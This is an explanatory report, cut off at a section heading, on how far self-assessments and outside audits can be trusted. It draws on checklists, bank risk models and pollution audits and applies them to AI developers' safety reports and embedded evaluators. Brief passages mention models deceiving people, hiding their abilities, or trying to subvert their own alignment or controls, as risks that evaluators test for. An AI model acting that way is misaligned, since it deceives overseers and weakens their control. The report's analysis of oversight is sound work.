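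More than a quarter of the "yes" answers went unconfirmed, even though anyone could check them by opening the submission and the respondents knew that reviewers would read it. If people get this wrong, errors are probably more common on questions like "Have you assessed the risks to vulnerable groups?", where the reader has no document to check.

This may have an innocent explanation. Busy reviewers may have overlooked a link, or authors may have answered "yes" because they planned to release their code later. The conference expected code only for accepted papers, and only by the final version, by which time 74.4% of papers had a link. Comments on a similar checklist support this second explanation, because some authors who planned to release their code later answered "yes", while others in the same position answered "no" or "not applicable". Answering "yes" early and then releasing the code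 is a much smaller fault than making up an answer, but in both cases reviewers didn't have the code when they needed it.

*Reproducibility in NLP* (Magnusson, Smith and Dodge, 2023) analysed 10,405 checklists that researchers had to complete when submitting papers to four conferences on natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with human language. Nobody checked the answers one by one against the papers, but their pattern hints that some may be unreliable. Papers with more "yes" answers were more likely to be accepted, except that those with a "yes" to every item did worse than the trend predicted. Magnusson and colleagues suspect that some of these researchers ticked everything just to get through the form.

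That is plausible, but another explanation also fits. One item applies only to papers that collect new data, so an author who truthfully ticked every box must have written such a paper, and reviewers accepted those less often. An all-yes form is therefore little more than a reason to look more closely.

Many authors were willing to give unflattering answers. In a quarter of the NLP submissions, they said that they provided no link to their data. In 14.1% of the submissions with newly collected data, they admitted that they didn't describe how they had collected it. The conferences required authors to answer the questions but not to follow any of the practices on the list, so they had little to lose by answering "no". A "yes" from an AI developer that could lose a contract by answering "no" deserves less trust than a "yes" from these authors.

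The 71.5% figure is less distorted by selection than anything from the defence cases, because reviewers looked at submissions in general and not just at suspicious ones. It covers only authors who answered "yes" to a single question at one conference, so it leaves out those who provided code but forgot to say so.

### What the errors have in common

The errors mostly favoured the people who reported on themselves. The checks were partly responsible for this pattern, since a reviewer who verifies only the "yes" answers can't discover a false "no", and a security auditor looks for missing safeguards. But the Danish video could have revealed errors in either direction. The record differed significantly from the video on 21 of the 28 items, and was more favourable on 20 of those.

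Self-reports were most accurate about distinct events that everyone present could see. Danish teams did confirm the patient's identity before the first cut, and British teams did attempt most of their time-outs. Self-reports were less accurate about whether someone had done something completely. Several defence contractors used multifactor authentication, but not on every workstation. An AI company that answers "yes" to "Do you test your models for dangerous capabilities?" may likewise have tested its flagship model but not the cheaper version that most customers use.

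People also reported intentions as if they were facts. Some authors counted code they had not yet released, and the Missile Defense Agency's official accepted a written plan as though it described finished work. The question about code was precise enough that anyone could check the answer, which suggests that being precise about the subject isn't enough. A form also has to make clear which systems an answer covers and the date on which it was true.

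Honest misunderstanding explains a good part of this tilt towards favourable answers, probably more in surgery and at conferences than in defence. A person who reads "tested" or "provided" loosely will answer "yes" too often and almost never "no" too often, although misunderstandings about the risk of inhaling stomach contents produced roughly as many errors in each direction. The tilt alone therefore doesn't prove dishonesty. That takes further evidence, such as MORSECORP's failure to correct its score once it knew the score was wrong.

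The contractors' belief that their buildings were secure enough falls between misreading a question and lying. Similar beliefs may be the most likely source of false yeses among AI developers. An engineer who believes that the hiring software can't be biased, because it never sees an applicant's sex, may consider the bias question dealt with and tick the box. Better wording would help a colleague who misread the question, but not this engineer, who understood it and thinks it doesn't matter.

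None of these cases gives an error rate that can be applied to AI developers, and the most dramatic ones are the least suitable. Suppose 1,000 developers assess themselves and 100 give a seriously false answer. Employees tip off the authorities about 20 developers, and investigators find that 18 of them gave false answers. The published cases would then show an error rate of 90%, although the true rate is 10%. Direct observation has the opposite bias, because surgeons who know they are being watched probably follow the checklist more carefully than usual, which makes their records look more accurate than they are. Measuring the rate for AI developers would require checking a random sample of completed forms, including both the favourable and the unfavourable answers.

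## Independence: how the developer's stake affects the answers

The hiring-software company may lose a sale if it answers "no" to the question about bias testing. It would have this stake even if the question were perfectly clear and the person answering knew every detail of the software. Most developers that assess themselves have a similar stake. How much it distorts their answers depends on how much they can gain and how much freedom the form gives them in answering.

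### How a stake gets into the answers

Deliberate misstatement is the most obvious way a developer's stake can affect its answers. For example, someone at the company knows that nobody ran the test and ticks "yes" anyway. This is also the riskiest way for the company, because emails or a colleague can expose the lie.

A developer's stake can bias its answers without anyone lying. When a question is vague, several answers are defensible, and people tend to choose the one that suits them. Even Marino and colleagues' legal experts, who had nothing to gain, sometimes disagreed widely about risk management, so a developer scoring its own system could sincerely choose the most favourable score. A specific question, such as "On what date did you last run the test?", would leave it far fewer defensible answers.

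A developer can also choose what to test and what to report. Suppose the hiring software is borderline, so that each bias test has an even chance of a clean result. If the company runs five independent tests and publishes only the best, it has a 97% chance of having a clean result to publish (1 − 0.5⁵). Every number it publishes is true, and an auditor who checks the published test against its log will find nothing wrong.

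The developer usually also controls the wording and timing of the result. It can describe the same finding as "no evidence of bias" or as "too few older applicants to tell". It can publish the assessment after customers have signed contracts. If it wrote the standard, it can also revise the standard before publishing the result.

A remedy for one of these problems may do nothing about another. Fines deter lies but have little effect on a judgement the assessor sincerely believes, and checking published results won't reveal a test the company never mentioned.

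### Why more answers from the same company don't help

Averaging several people's scores can make a form much more reliable, but it doesn't remove a bias that those people share. Each assessor's score has three parts:

score = true value + shared bias + individual error

Assessors' individual errors tend to cancel out, so averaging *n* independent assessments divides the typical size of those individual errors by √*n*. Averaging does not reduce a bias that all the assessors share.

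Suppose the hiring software deserves 60 out of 100, the company's staff overrate it by 10 points on average, and their individual errors have a standard deviation of 8 points. One employee's score will typically fall within 8 points of 70, and the average of sixteen employees' scores within 2 points of 70. One employee might give the correct score of 60 by chance, but the average would almost never be that low. Asking more employees gives the customer a steadier number that is still 10 points too high.

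An outsider who sees only the company's own scores can't tell how much of a score is bias. To find out, they need either later outcomes to compare the scores with or scores from assessors with a different stake. Researchers studying banks have had both.

### Banks that rate their own borrowers

Banks must fund part of their lending with their shareholders' money, called capital, so they can absorb losses. The first international rules required the same proportion of capital for all ordinary company loans. The Basel II rules, which regulators proposed in 2004, let banks estimate each borrower's probability of default and hold less capital against safer loans. A bank therefore gains by reporting low risk. For a typical company loan, lowering the estimate from 1.5% to 0.8% reduces the amount that counts towards the capital requirement from about 90% of the loan to 75%.

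Banks' risk estimates also differ for reasons other than self-interest. Firestone and Rezende (2013), in *Are Banks' Internal Risk Parameters Consistent?*, compared nine large US banks' estimates for loans they had in common. The estimates varied widely, but only a few banks were systematically higher or lower than the others, so much of the disagreement looked like random error.

Plosser and Santos (2014), in *Banks’ Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models*, tested whether banks' risk estimates followed their interests. They used regulators' data from 2010 to 2013 on large loans that several banks had made together, covering 15 banks and 7,569 borrowers. Each bank had to estimate the chance that the same borrower would default, so differences between borrowers couldn't explain differences between the estimates. For each loan, they measured how far a bank's estimate was from the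 median of the banks reporting on it. On average, one bank's estimates were 25% below the median and another's were 69% above it.

Banks with the least capital relative to their risks had the most to gain from low risk estimates, and they reported lower risk than better-capitalized banks. A bank's estimates were about 0.07 percentage points lower for each percentage point less in its capital ratio. Across whole loan portfolios, the gap between banks with little capital and banks with plenty reached about one percentage point, which is large compared with the median estimate of 0.7%. By the 2014 paper's calculation, such a gap could change the capital required for a typical loan by as much as a third, while slides for *Banks’ Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models* give a figure of up to 20%.

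An incompetent bank should make errors in both directions, so lack of skill doesn't explain this pattern. A bank with little capital might be more optimistic by temperament, so Plosser and Santos also compared each bank with itself over time. Its risk estimates still tended to be lower when its capital was lower. The link was stronger for privately held borrowers. There is less public information about them and a bank has more discretion, much as a developer does when a question is vague. The published version, *Banks’ Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models* (2018), reports the same pattern.

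But the study compared the banks' risk estimates with one another, not with what later happened to the borrowers. If all the banks understated the risk, the median estimate would also be too low.

*The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) compares banks' estimates of default risk with actual defaults. German banks that adopted the new rules from 2007 moved their loans across in stages, as supervisors approved the risk model for each group of loans. The same firm could therefore owe money to one bank whose estimate determined that bank's capital requirement and to another whose estimate did not yet affect it. For the same firm in the same year, the estimates that affected capital requirements were 22% to 29% lower than those that didn't.

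The low estimates were also wrong, because firms whose loans were under the new rules defaulted more often than the banks had predicted. The estimates that didn't affect capital showed no such downward bias. Behn and colleagues roughly estimated that the banks would have needed €34.7 billion more capital, an increase of 76%, if the rules had used actual default rates.

It seems nobody had to falsify an estimate to produce this result. When an existing loan moved to the new rules, the bank's estimate for it didn't change significantly. But estimates for new loans from the year after the reform understated defaults by more than estimates for loans from the year before, by about 0.8 percentage points in 2009 and about 1 point in 2010. In *The Limits of Model‐Based Regulation* (*Journal of Finance*, 2022), Behn and colleagues conclude that the incentive affected how well the models performed,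 even though supervisors had approved them. The banks also charged higher interest on the loans under the new rules, which suggests that they knew these loans were risky.

Banking is a favourable setting for self-assessment because "default" has a fairly clear meaning, defaults are common enough to check estimates against, and supervisors examine the banks' models in advance. Few AI self-assessments have any of these advantages, so their answers could be more biased than the banks'. They could also be less biased, because many AI forms have no direct consequences, whereas a low estimate reduces the capital a bank must hold against every loan. The bank figures can't be applied to AI, but they are a reason to suspect bias in any form whose answers decide how many duties a developer has.

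### What developers choose to publish

There is better evidence on what AI developers report than on how much they slant their answers in their own favor. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, by Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, examined 186 reports that developers published when releasing a model and 248 later sources, 211 of them entirely from third parties. The researchers scored each report on seven topics, giving 0 for no evaluation, 1 for a vague sentence such as "We check for X", and 3 for enough detail to understand the result properly.

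First-party reporting averaged 0.77 and third-party evaluations averaged 2.64. The comparison favors third-party evaluations because the researchers found them by searching for each topic. A privacy study is bound to cover privacy in some detail, while a developer's release report scores 0 on every topic it omits. The scores also measure the level of detail, not the quality of the evaluations.

The developers' own scores by topic are more informative. The averages below come from the study's quarterly figures for the release reports.

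| Topic | All 186 reports | 2022 (17 reports) | First nine months of 2025 (47 reports) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive content, such as hate speech | 0.91 | 1.12 | 0.81 |
| Unequal performance across groups | 0.72 | 0.94 | 0.68 |
| Bias and stereotypes | 0.70 | 0.94 | 0.57 |
| Environmental costs | 0.66 | 1.71 | 0.23 |
| Financial costs | 0.54 | 0.65 | 0.36 |
| Privacy | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.23 |
| Data and moderation labour | 0.12 | 0.35 | 0.06 |

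(The seven averages for all 186 reports come to 0.56 overall, so the study's figure of 0.77 probably covers a slightly different set.)

Some of the decline could reflect a change in which companies released models, but Reuel and colleagues also found declines within companies. Meta reported its bias evaluations in detail for its early Llama models but mentioned them only vaguely in its most recent release. The decline wasn't uniform, and the average for bias rose again in the third quarter of 2025.

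The researchers also interviewed ten people from organisations that develop models. One, from a for-profit company, said evaluations often happen only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". The same person said bias was not a priority in the current political climate and was "something we downplay". Another called the environment "a touchy subject" and said companies reported nothing because they didn't want to look bad.

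Other interviewees gave more innocent reasons, such as a lack of staff and of good methods for measuring social impacts. Those reasons are plausible for privacy and labour, which developers have never reported well. They don't explain the fall in environmental reporting, since developers had already shown they could do it.

A developer's stake can also lead to more testing. Sensitive content got the most attention, and interviewees linked this to companies' fear for their reputations. A screenshot of a chatbot insulting a customer can embarrass its developer in a way that the electricity used in training doesn't. A long section on one danger in a developer's report may therefore reflect the company's fear of embarrassment, and a short section on another doesn't show that the danger is small.

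### Ruling on one's own threshold

Developers of frontier models judge their models against safety frameworks they wrote themselves. California's Senate Bill 53, in effect since January 2026, applies to large AI companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue, according to Fortune (2026). It requires them to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it, but lets them choose most of what it contains.

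On 5 February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model and the first that the company treated as "High" in cybersecurity capability. According to the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that level, but could not rule it out because the model had passed the thresholds on all three of the company's cybersecurity tests. OpenAI therefore applied the matching safeguards against misuse.

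The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken its own framework and therefore the law. The framework required safeguards against the model itself misbehaving, for example by deceiving people or hiding its abilities (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). The group said OpenAI appeared not to have put these in place before the release.

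OpenAI replied that it was "confident in our compliance" and that the group had misread the framework. In its view, the extra safeguards are necessary only when a model has both high cybersecurity capability and long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It said GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown such autonomy in OpenAI's tests, and that internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed this. It also called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the meaning in the safety report released with the model. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode, who had read the documents, didn't find them ambiguous. California's Attorney General would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

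OpenAI may be right about what its framework meant, and its unfavourable ruling about its own model shows that it doesn't always choose the convenient answer. But it treated the two uncertainties differently. It assumed that the model had high cybersecurity capability because it couldn't be sure either way. For long-range autonomy, it concluded from indirect tests that the model lacked the capability, while admitting that it had no definitive way to measure it. The test results partly justify the difference, since the model reached the cybersecurity thresholds and, by OpenAI's account, did not show autonomy on the indirect tests. The Midas Project replied that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already topped public benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

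The timing of OpenAI's clarification is harder to defend, because the company published it in the same document that announced the model, when it already knew which reading of the rule would allow the release. The same clarification would have been much better evidence of what the framework had always meant if OpenAI had published it six months earlier.

Companies can also change their rules openly. NPR's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (July 2026) described a third-party review of leading developers. The review reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models approached specified dangers. Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. The review appears to be the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), for which seven experts graded nine companies on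 37 indicators and gave Anthropic the highest overall grade, a C+.

Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) points out that the institute has long campaigned for strong action on AI risk and that several panel members share its concerns. This is a reason to be cautious about the grades, which depend on the panel's judgement. It matters less for the finding about pledges, because anyone can compare the old and new versions of a published framework.

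A company can have a respectable reason to drop a pledge to pause. If it pauses alone, a less careful competitor may take the lead. But its statement that "we complied with our framework" is then weaker evidence than it seems, because readers also need to know which version of the framework the company means and what it removed.

Commercial pressure can affect the assessment itself. David Robinson, who led the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, resigned in the autumn of 2026. He wrote that AI companies were not being "nearly careful enough" and that OpenAI's rush from one launch to the next left too little room for care (The News International, *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*, 2026). He also told NPR's Scott Simon that the company's culture was "broken" (Simon, *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*, 2026). OpenAI answered that it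 keeps strengthening its safety and security practices.

Robinson was unusually well placed to see how the company produced its reports. His criticism is about haste and doesn't show that any particular report was false. But even if everything in a report is true, a rushed team may have left out tests it had no time to run.

### The case for the developer as assessor

Despite these problems, there are good reasons to ask developers to assess their own systems. The developer knows what data it used, which tests failed and which fixes it tried. Its engineers can examine parts of the system that customers never see, and may recognise a fault from a single odd result. According to *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, this expertise is why California's law relies on companies to design their own risk management, with government bodies checking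 their claims.

Only the developer can answer some questions about a model. An outsider can test a finished model for bias, but can't work out from its answers who labelled the training data, what those workers earned or how much computing power the developer used. Reuel and colleagues found almost no third-party reporting on data and moderation labour. Only about 8% of developers' own reports covered it, but those reports were nearly the only source.

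The developer decides whether to release the system and can repair it, so it ought to be responsible for the system's safety. If an outside body did all the assessing, the developer could treat safety as the assessor's problem and, after an accident, cite the certificate in its defense. A developer that has to sign its own assessment has more reason to look for faults before someone else finds them.

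Regulators had similar reasons for relying on banks. The new rules were meant to use what banks knew about their borrowers, which a flat charge on every company loan did not reflect. Behn and colleagues accept that the reform may have had benefits, such as more lending, that they didn't weigh against its drawbacks.

A developer's inside knowledge could let it give the best answer, but the customer or regulator also needs the developer to share that knowledge. The banks often didn't share theirs. Plosser and Santos found that estimates reported by banks with little capital were worse at explaining the interest rates those banks charged. These banks apparently priced their loans using information they left out of their reports to regulators. A developer might likewise discuss a model's weaknesses frankly in an internal meeting and then submit a reassuring self-assessment.

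The argument is therefore strongest for facts that only the developer knows and its records can support, such as where its data came from. It is weaker for a conclusion such as "the remaining risk is acceptable", where the developer both knows the most and has the most at stake.

### What a separate review team can fix

Many companies give the assessment to a team outside the product line to reduce bias while keeping inside knowledge. At the hiring-software company, this could be a small group that didn't build the software, has no sales target and reports to someone other than the head of product.

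The members of such a team haven't spent a year defending the design, so they are less likely to read a vague question in the product's favour. They can ask for a log of the bias test and find that there isn't one. They can also insist on seeing the results of all five bias tests instead of only the best, provided the product team has to record every test before running it.

Internal reviewers depend on the same employer as the product team. Losing a contract hurts the whole company, and a reviewer who blocks too many launches may worry about her job. She may also have to rely on the product team for information. Adding more internal reviewers doesn't remove whatever bias comes from working there, because they all share it.

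The German banks' estimates were too low even though risk management teams continually checked and adjusted the models and supervisors oversaw the work. Plosser and Santos suggest this is partly because banks allocate capital internally, so individual departments also gain from low estimates. Putting reviewers in a separate department does little if their budget still depends on the result.

The team's authority matters as much as its place in the company. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviews evidence on whether a model has crossed a threshold, but the company's leadership can override the group, according to the Future of Life Institute's index, which recommends removing that power. The index also found it unclear whether any internal body at Google DeepMind can stop a release without the executives' agreement. A review team that cannot stop a release can still improve the assessment by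 recording its disagreement. But if the executives also decide what the company publishes, a customer may never learn that the team objected.

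## What outside assessors add, and what they depend on

The hiring-software company could pay an outside auditor, who has no product to defend, to test its product instead of relying on an internal review team. But if the company picks the auditor, pays the fee and decides whether to hire the same firm next year, the auditor could also lose business by reporting that the product is biased. Economists have measured the effect of this conflict of interest in pollution control, where they could check the auditors' figures against a second set of measurements.

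### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants that could pollute heavily must submit an environmental audit every year. An audit firm visits for about a day in each of three seasons, measures pollutants in the waste water and chimney gases, and reports to the plant and the state regulator. These third-party assessments had strong formal safeguards. Audit teams needed a new certificate every two years, no firm could audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and a firm could lose its certification for filing false reports. But the plants chose and paid their auditors, and the going price for an audit was often lower than the cost of taking the measurements, so some auditors were evidently not taking them all.

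In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues report a two-year experiment they ran with the regulator on 473 plants. About half kept the old arrangement. For the rest, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them from a common pool, at a flat rate high enough to cover the cost of real measurements. Staff from engineering colleges rechecked a random 20% of the readings on unannounced visits. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were closer to the rechecks.

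Near the end, the colleges rechecked plants in both groups. The table gives the share of airborne particle readings that fell between 75% and 100% of the legal limit.

| Arrangement | Auditors' readings | Rechecks |
|---|---|---|
| Plant chooses and pays the auditor | 73% | 19% |
| Random assignment, common pool, rechecks | 39% | 14% |

Under the old arrangement, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles, but the rechecks found that 59% did. Across all pollutants, 29% of readings under that arrangement falsely showed compliance, and the reform cut that share by about 80%. Better auditors joining the scheme can't explain the improvement, because auditing firms that worked under both arrangements at the same time reported higher pollution at the plants that had not hired them.

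Plants under the reform also polluted less than control plants, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audit visits. The reduction was mostly in water pollution at the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties. The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. Part of the estimate comes from a few control plants with extremely high readings. Capping the most extreme readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14, although Duflo and colleagues had good reasons to think those readings were real.

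The experiment tested the changes as a package, so it can't show which of them caused the effect. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on each other. Rechecks alone, for example, give a weak incentive to an auditor who still wants the plant to rehire him. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonuses began, which suggests that the bonuses had their own effect, but the researchers had not randomised the timing.

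The Gujarat auditors were outsiders, and their reports were still badly biased, which shows that third-party assessors are not necessarily independent. The case is less useful as a guide to assessing AI. A second team can measure the same chimney's emissions ten days later and compare the result with a legal limit, but nobody has an equivalent test for whether a model would deceive its developer.

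### Evaluators inside AI companies

Until recently, most outside evaluators of frontier models had limited access and little time. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the company began giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates these models. Anthropic's reason was that it can't publish everything relevant to its safety work, since some of it could help malicious actors or competitors. An outsider who sees that material can at least report reasoned conclusions about it.

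Six METR employees now work in Anthropic's offices. Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions, Boero reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), but it can require them to redact certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

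The redaction right is meant to be narrow, but it has already had a large effect. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how far AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for them. Anthropic said the redactions removed confidential information that could help other developers move faster, which may well be true. METR had the right to disclose that the redactions had happened and whether its findings depended on them, so readers know that evidence is missing but can't examine it. For them, much of the assessment is still an attestation, though from an organisation with less at stake than Anthropic.

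The public usually hears only the developer's opinion on whether its models have crossed its own thresholds, and an outside assessor can add a second. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but also considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The evaluators had seen the private version of Anthropic's report.

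OpenAI followed in November with agreements for four assessors, METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, according to its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay. Each works within an agreed scope. Apollo has six people at OpenAI for four months to study whether models try to subvert their own or their successors' alignment or controls, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce has six weeks to review the scope and quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

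OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) described the pilot as much more restrictive. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) praised OpenAI for its choice of assessors and for acting voluntarily, but he too concluded that the agreements fall short of Altman's pledge.

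The new pilot's terms are still an improvement on OpenAI's earlier ones. When METR (2026) evaluated the model GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the post before METR could publish it. Under the pilot, Apollo has the right to explain publicly what conditions limited its work. This is valuable because a reader who knows that an assessor never saw the training data can give the conclusion less weight.

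These arrangements are closer to Gujarat's reformed system in how assessors are paid than in who chooses them. METR accepts no compensation for its risk assessments, though companies give it access and free use of their models, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. But the developer still chooses the assessor. *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) proposes a body that would accredit and fund evaluators, which would bring AI assessment closer to Gujarat's common pool.

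METR has also evaluated models from DeepSeek and Qwen without the companies' involvement. METR could do this because those developers let anyone download their models. This kind of assessment needs nobody's permission, but it can't show how a company trains or monitors its models.

### Who counts as independent

In September 2026 more than a hundred researchers and heads of organisations signed *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter from the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of outside evaluators. The signatories ask that AI companies neither own nor govern the evaluators and have no other significant business with them, and that no payment depend on the findings. They say evaluators should keep full editorial control and have direct contact with the company's board. They also ask companies to bring in several organisations with different expertise, give them the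 same access as highly privileged employees, and not retaliate over unflattering results. They want redactions to be time-limited and to protect only critical interests, such as security, privacy and intellectual property.

The letter refers to AEF-1, a more detailed standard that the Forum issued in December 2025. Transluce's *Governance* page describes it as a standard and checklist for third-party evaluations. Transluce founded and chairs the Forum, and is also one of OpenAI's four assessors. Under AEF-1, the developer must not control the evaluator organisationally or financially, and the evaluator must disclose potential conflicts of interest.

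In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, the researcher Joe Bak-Coleman (2026) argued that many of the Forum's twelve members share staff, funders and board members with one another and with the AI industry. People involved in the project replied by directing him to AEF-1. He read it and published a second essay on 3 December.

Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, objects that the standard covers only whether evaluation staff "simultaneously work for" the developer or a direct competitor. Someone who left the developer last month or has a job offer from it can truthfully answer "no". In METR's assessment of Anthropic, the checklist recorded "No" for simultaneous employment even though one evaluator was discussing a job with Anthropic. By contrast, the European Medicines Agency bars experts who have worked for the drug industry in the previous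 three years (Future of Life Institute, 2026).

AEF-1 also doesn't expressly forbid control by a competitor. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in 2025, and Goodfire now assesses OpenAI. If Anthropic still holds its stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but wouldn't prohibit it. Bak-Coleman acknowledges that the public announcements don't show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. A stake like this could also make an assessor harsher, so readers can't assume that every conflict of interest leads to a more lenient assessment.

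Some of these criticisms are easier to answer than others. METR itself disclosed the job talks, in the section of its report that Bak-Coleman uses as his source. The Forum calls AEF-1's conditions "minimum" and concedes in its letter that far more work is needed. A strict three-year rule would exclude many of the few people who know how to test these models.

But the job talks show a problem that longer rules won't remove, which is that the AEF-1 checklist is itself a self-assessment. Evaluators use it to judge their own independence. The answer "no" was true but left out what a reader wanted to know. A better question about recent and prospective employment would help, just as it would on a developer's form.

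Evaluators need the developer's permission for future access, and Bak-Coleman lists this among the pressures that AEF-1 can't address. Gyges (2026) goes further and answers "No" to the question in the paper's title, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit, that METR has too few staff, and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has.

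The point about authority is correct, and a bank could not dismiss a government supervisor it disliked. METR's work can still be useful, because an evaluator who can't stop a release can publish an inconvenient finding, as METR did about the early warning threshold. The developer could legally remove METR afterwards, but doing so would be conspicuous.

### From access to evidence

Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) asks how to ensure that outside assessors' access produces useful results. METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol shows that a measurement can be unreliable even when the assessor is independent and has extensive access. OpenAI gave METR the final model, a version without its usual safeguards, and the model's unedited written reasoning. METR tried to measure how long a software task the model could complete, and found that the result depended heavily on how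 it chose to score the model's attempts. Another team with the same access might have reported a quite different number.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members build these models, says outsiders can confirm the developer's work, test the system with their own methods, or supply expertise and staff that the developer lacks. Each approach has limits, which are easiest to see with the hiring software.

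| What the outsider does | With the hiring software | What this can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Reruns the developer's tests | Repeats the bias test on the same CVs | Applicants whom the test left out |
| Reviews the test's design | Asks whether equal selection rates show fairness | Mistakes made while running the test |
| Reviews the reasoning from results to conclusion | Asks whether the evidence supports "safe to use" | Differences between the documents and daily practice |
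| Uses its own tests | Writes new CVs and looks for unfair rankings | How the company collected its training data |

The Frontier Model Forum says outside assessment helps most when a model is near or past a dangerous threshold, when the safeguards are new, or when the subject is so specialised or secret that the company lacks the expertise. For a model far below any threshold, targeted confirmation may be enough. This is a sensible way to allocate scarce effort, but it depends on knowing how close the model is to a threshold, which the developer usually judges itself. The Forum also says developers choose when to bring in outsiders and how deeply to involve them. A developer that underestimates its model's capabilities would therefore order only a light check when a thorough one was needed.

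Outsiders are most valuable when they use methods the developer didn't choose. If an auditor reruns the company's bias test and gets the same figures, a customer learns only that the company reported the test correctly, whereas an auditor who writes new CVs and also finds no bias gives the customer evidence about the software.

### What companies do with the findings

A finding makes a system safer only if somebody acts on it. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (Casper, Singh and colleagues, 2026) covers 449 evaluation reports published by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations between March 2023 and August 2026. It counts 179 findings of significant risk in an identifiable model or developer. For 154 of these (86%), the researchers found no specific and proportionate public response from the company, such as a new safeguard or a change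 to the model.

The count includes a company's response only if the company publicly documented the change and attributed it to the finding. A company that fixed a fault quietly, or without crediting the evaluators, counts as not having responded. The true share of findings that companies ignored is therefore probably lower than 86%, but nobody outside the companies can say how much lower. Casper and colleagues documented some use in government policy for only 40 of 211 adverse findings, and just one case involved binding action.

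In Gujarat, more honest reports led plants to cut their pollution because the regulator read them and penalised the worst offenders, sometimes by cutting off their electricity. An AI developer that receives a bad report from assessors it invited usually faces embarrassment at most.

### When the law requires an outside audit

In July 2023, New York City began enforcing a law that requires outside audits of hiring software. An employer that uses software to score or rank applicants must have had an independent auditor check it for bias within the past year, and must publish a summary. The auditor can't have helped build, distribute or use the software, or have a financial interest in the employer or the vendor. As written, these rules meet several of the conditions for independence.

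However, the law only requires the auditor to compare selection rates by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of these, not by age or disability. The fictional hiring software that disadvantaged older women selected men and women at the same overall rate, so even an honest, independent auditor who made only the required comparisons would report equality between the sexes and miss the disadvantage to older women. The law also sets no pass mark, so a bad result doesn't by itself stop an employer from using the software.

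Enforcement was also weak. A December 2025 audit by the New York State Comptroller found that the city department in charge relied mainly on complaints and had received two in two years. Operators at the city's helpline sent three quarters of the auditors' test calls to the wrong place. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases.

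The department and the comptroller reached very different results, though neither had a stake in those companies' software. An outside check can be as unreliable as a self-assessment if the assessors don't look hard enough.

The US Department of Defense relies on private companies to check defence contractors' cybersecurity. In January 2025 its Inspector General reported that the department had not effectively implemented its process for authorising those companies, and so lacked assurance that they all met its requirements. A contractor's certificate gives a customer less confidence if nobody has properly checked the assessor who issued it, though the finding doesn't show that any assessor misjudged a contractor.

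Better authorisation would help only up to a point. Gujarat's auditors had the required degrees and certificates, but many still reported false readings. The rechecks exposed this because they tested the auditors' results instead of their qualifications. AI evaluation has little like a routine recheck, although several assessors could provide one by assessing the same model, reaching their conclusions separately and publishing their disagreements.

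Even a competent auditor with no conflicts and a sound method depends on what the developer hands over. If the hiring-software company shows her only the one clean bias test out of five, her report can be accurate and still mislead the customer. METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol drew partly on OpenAI's answers to a questionnaire, which are a self-assessment. This dependence is the best argument for letting evaluators work inside a company with an employee's access. An auditor who can search the test records and talk to the engineers privately might find the other four tests, if her agreement with the company lets her look for them.

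## How much weight a self-assessment deserves, and what raises it

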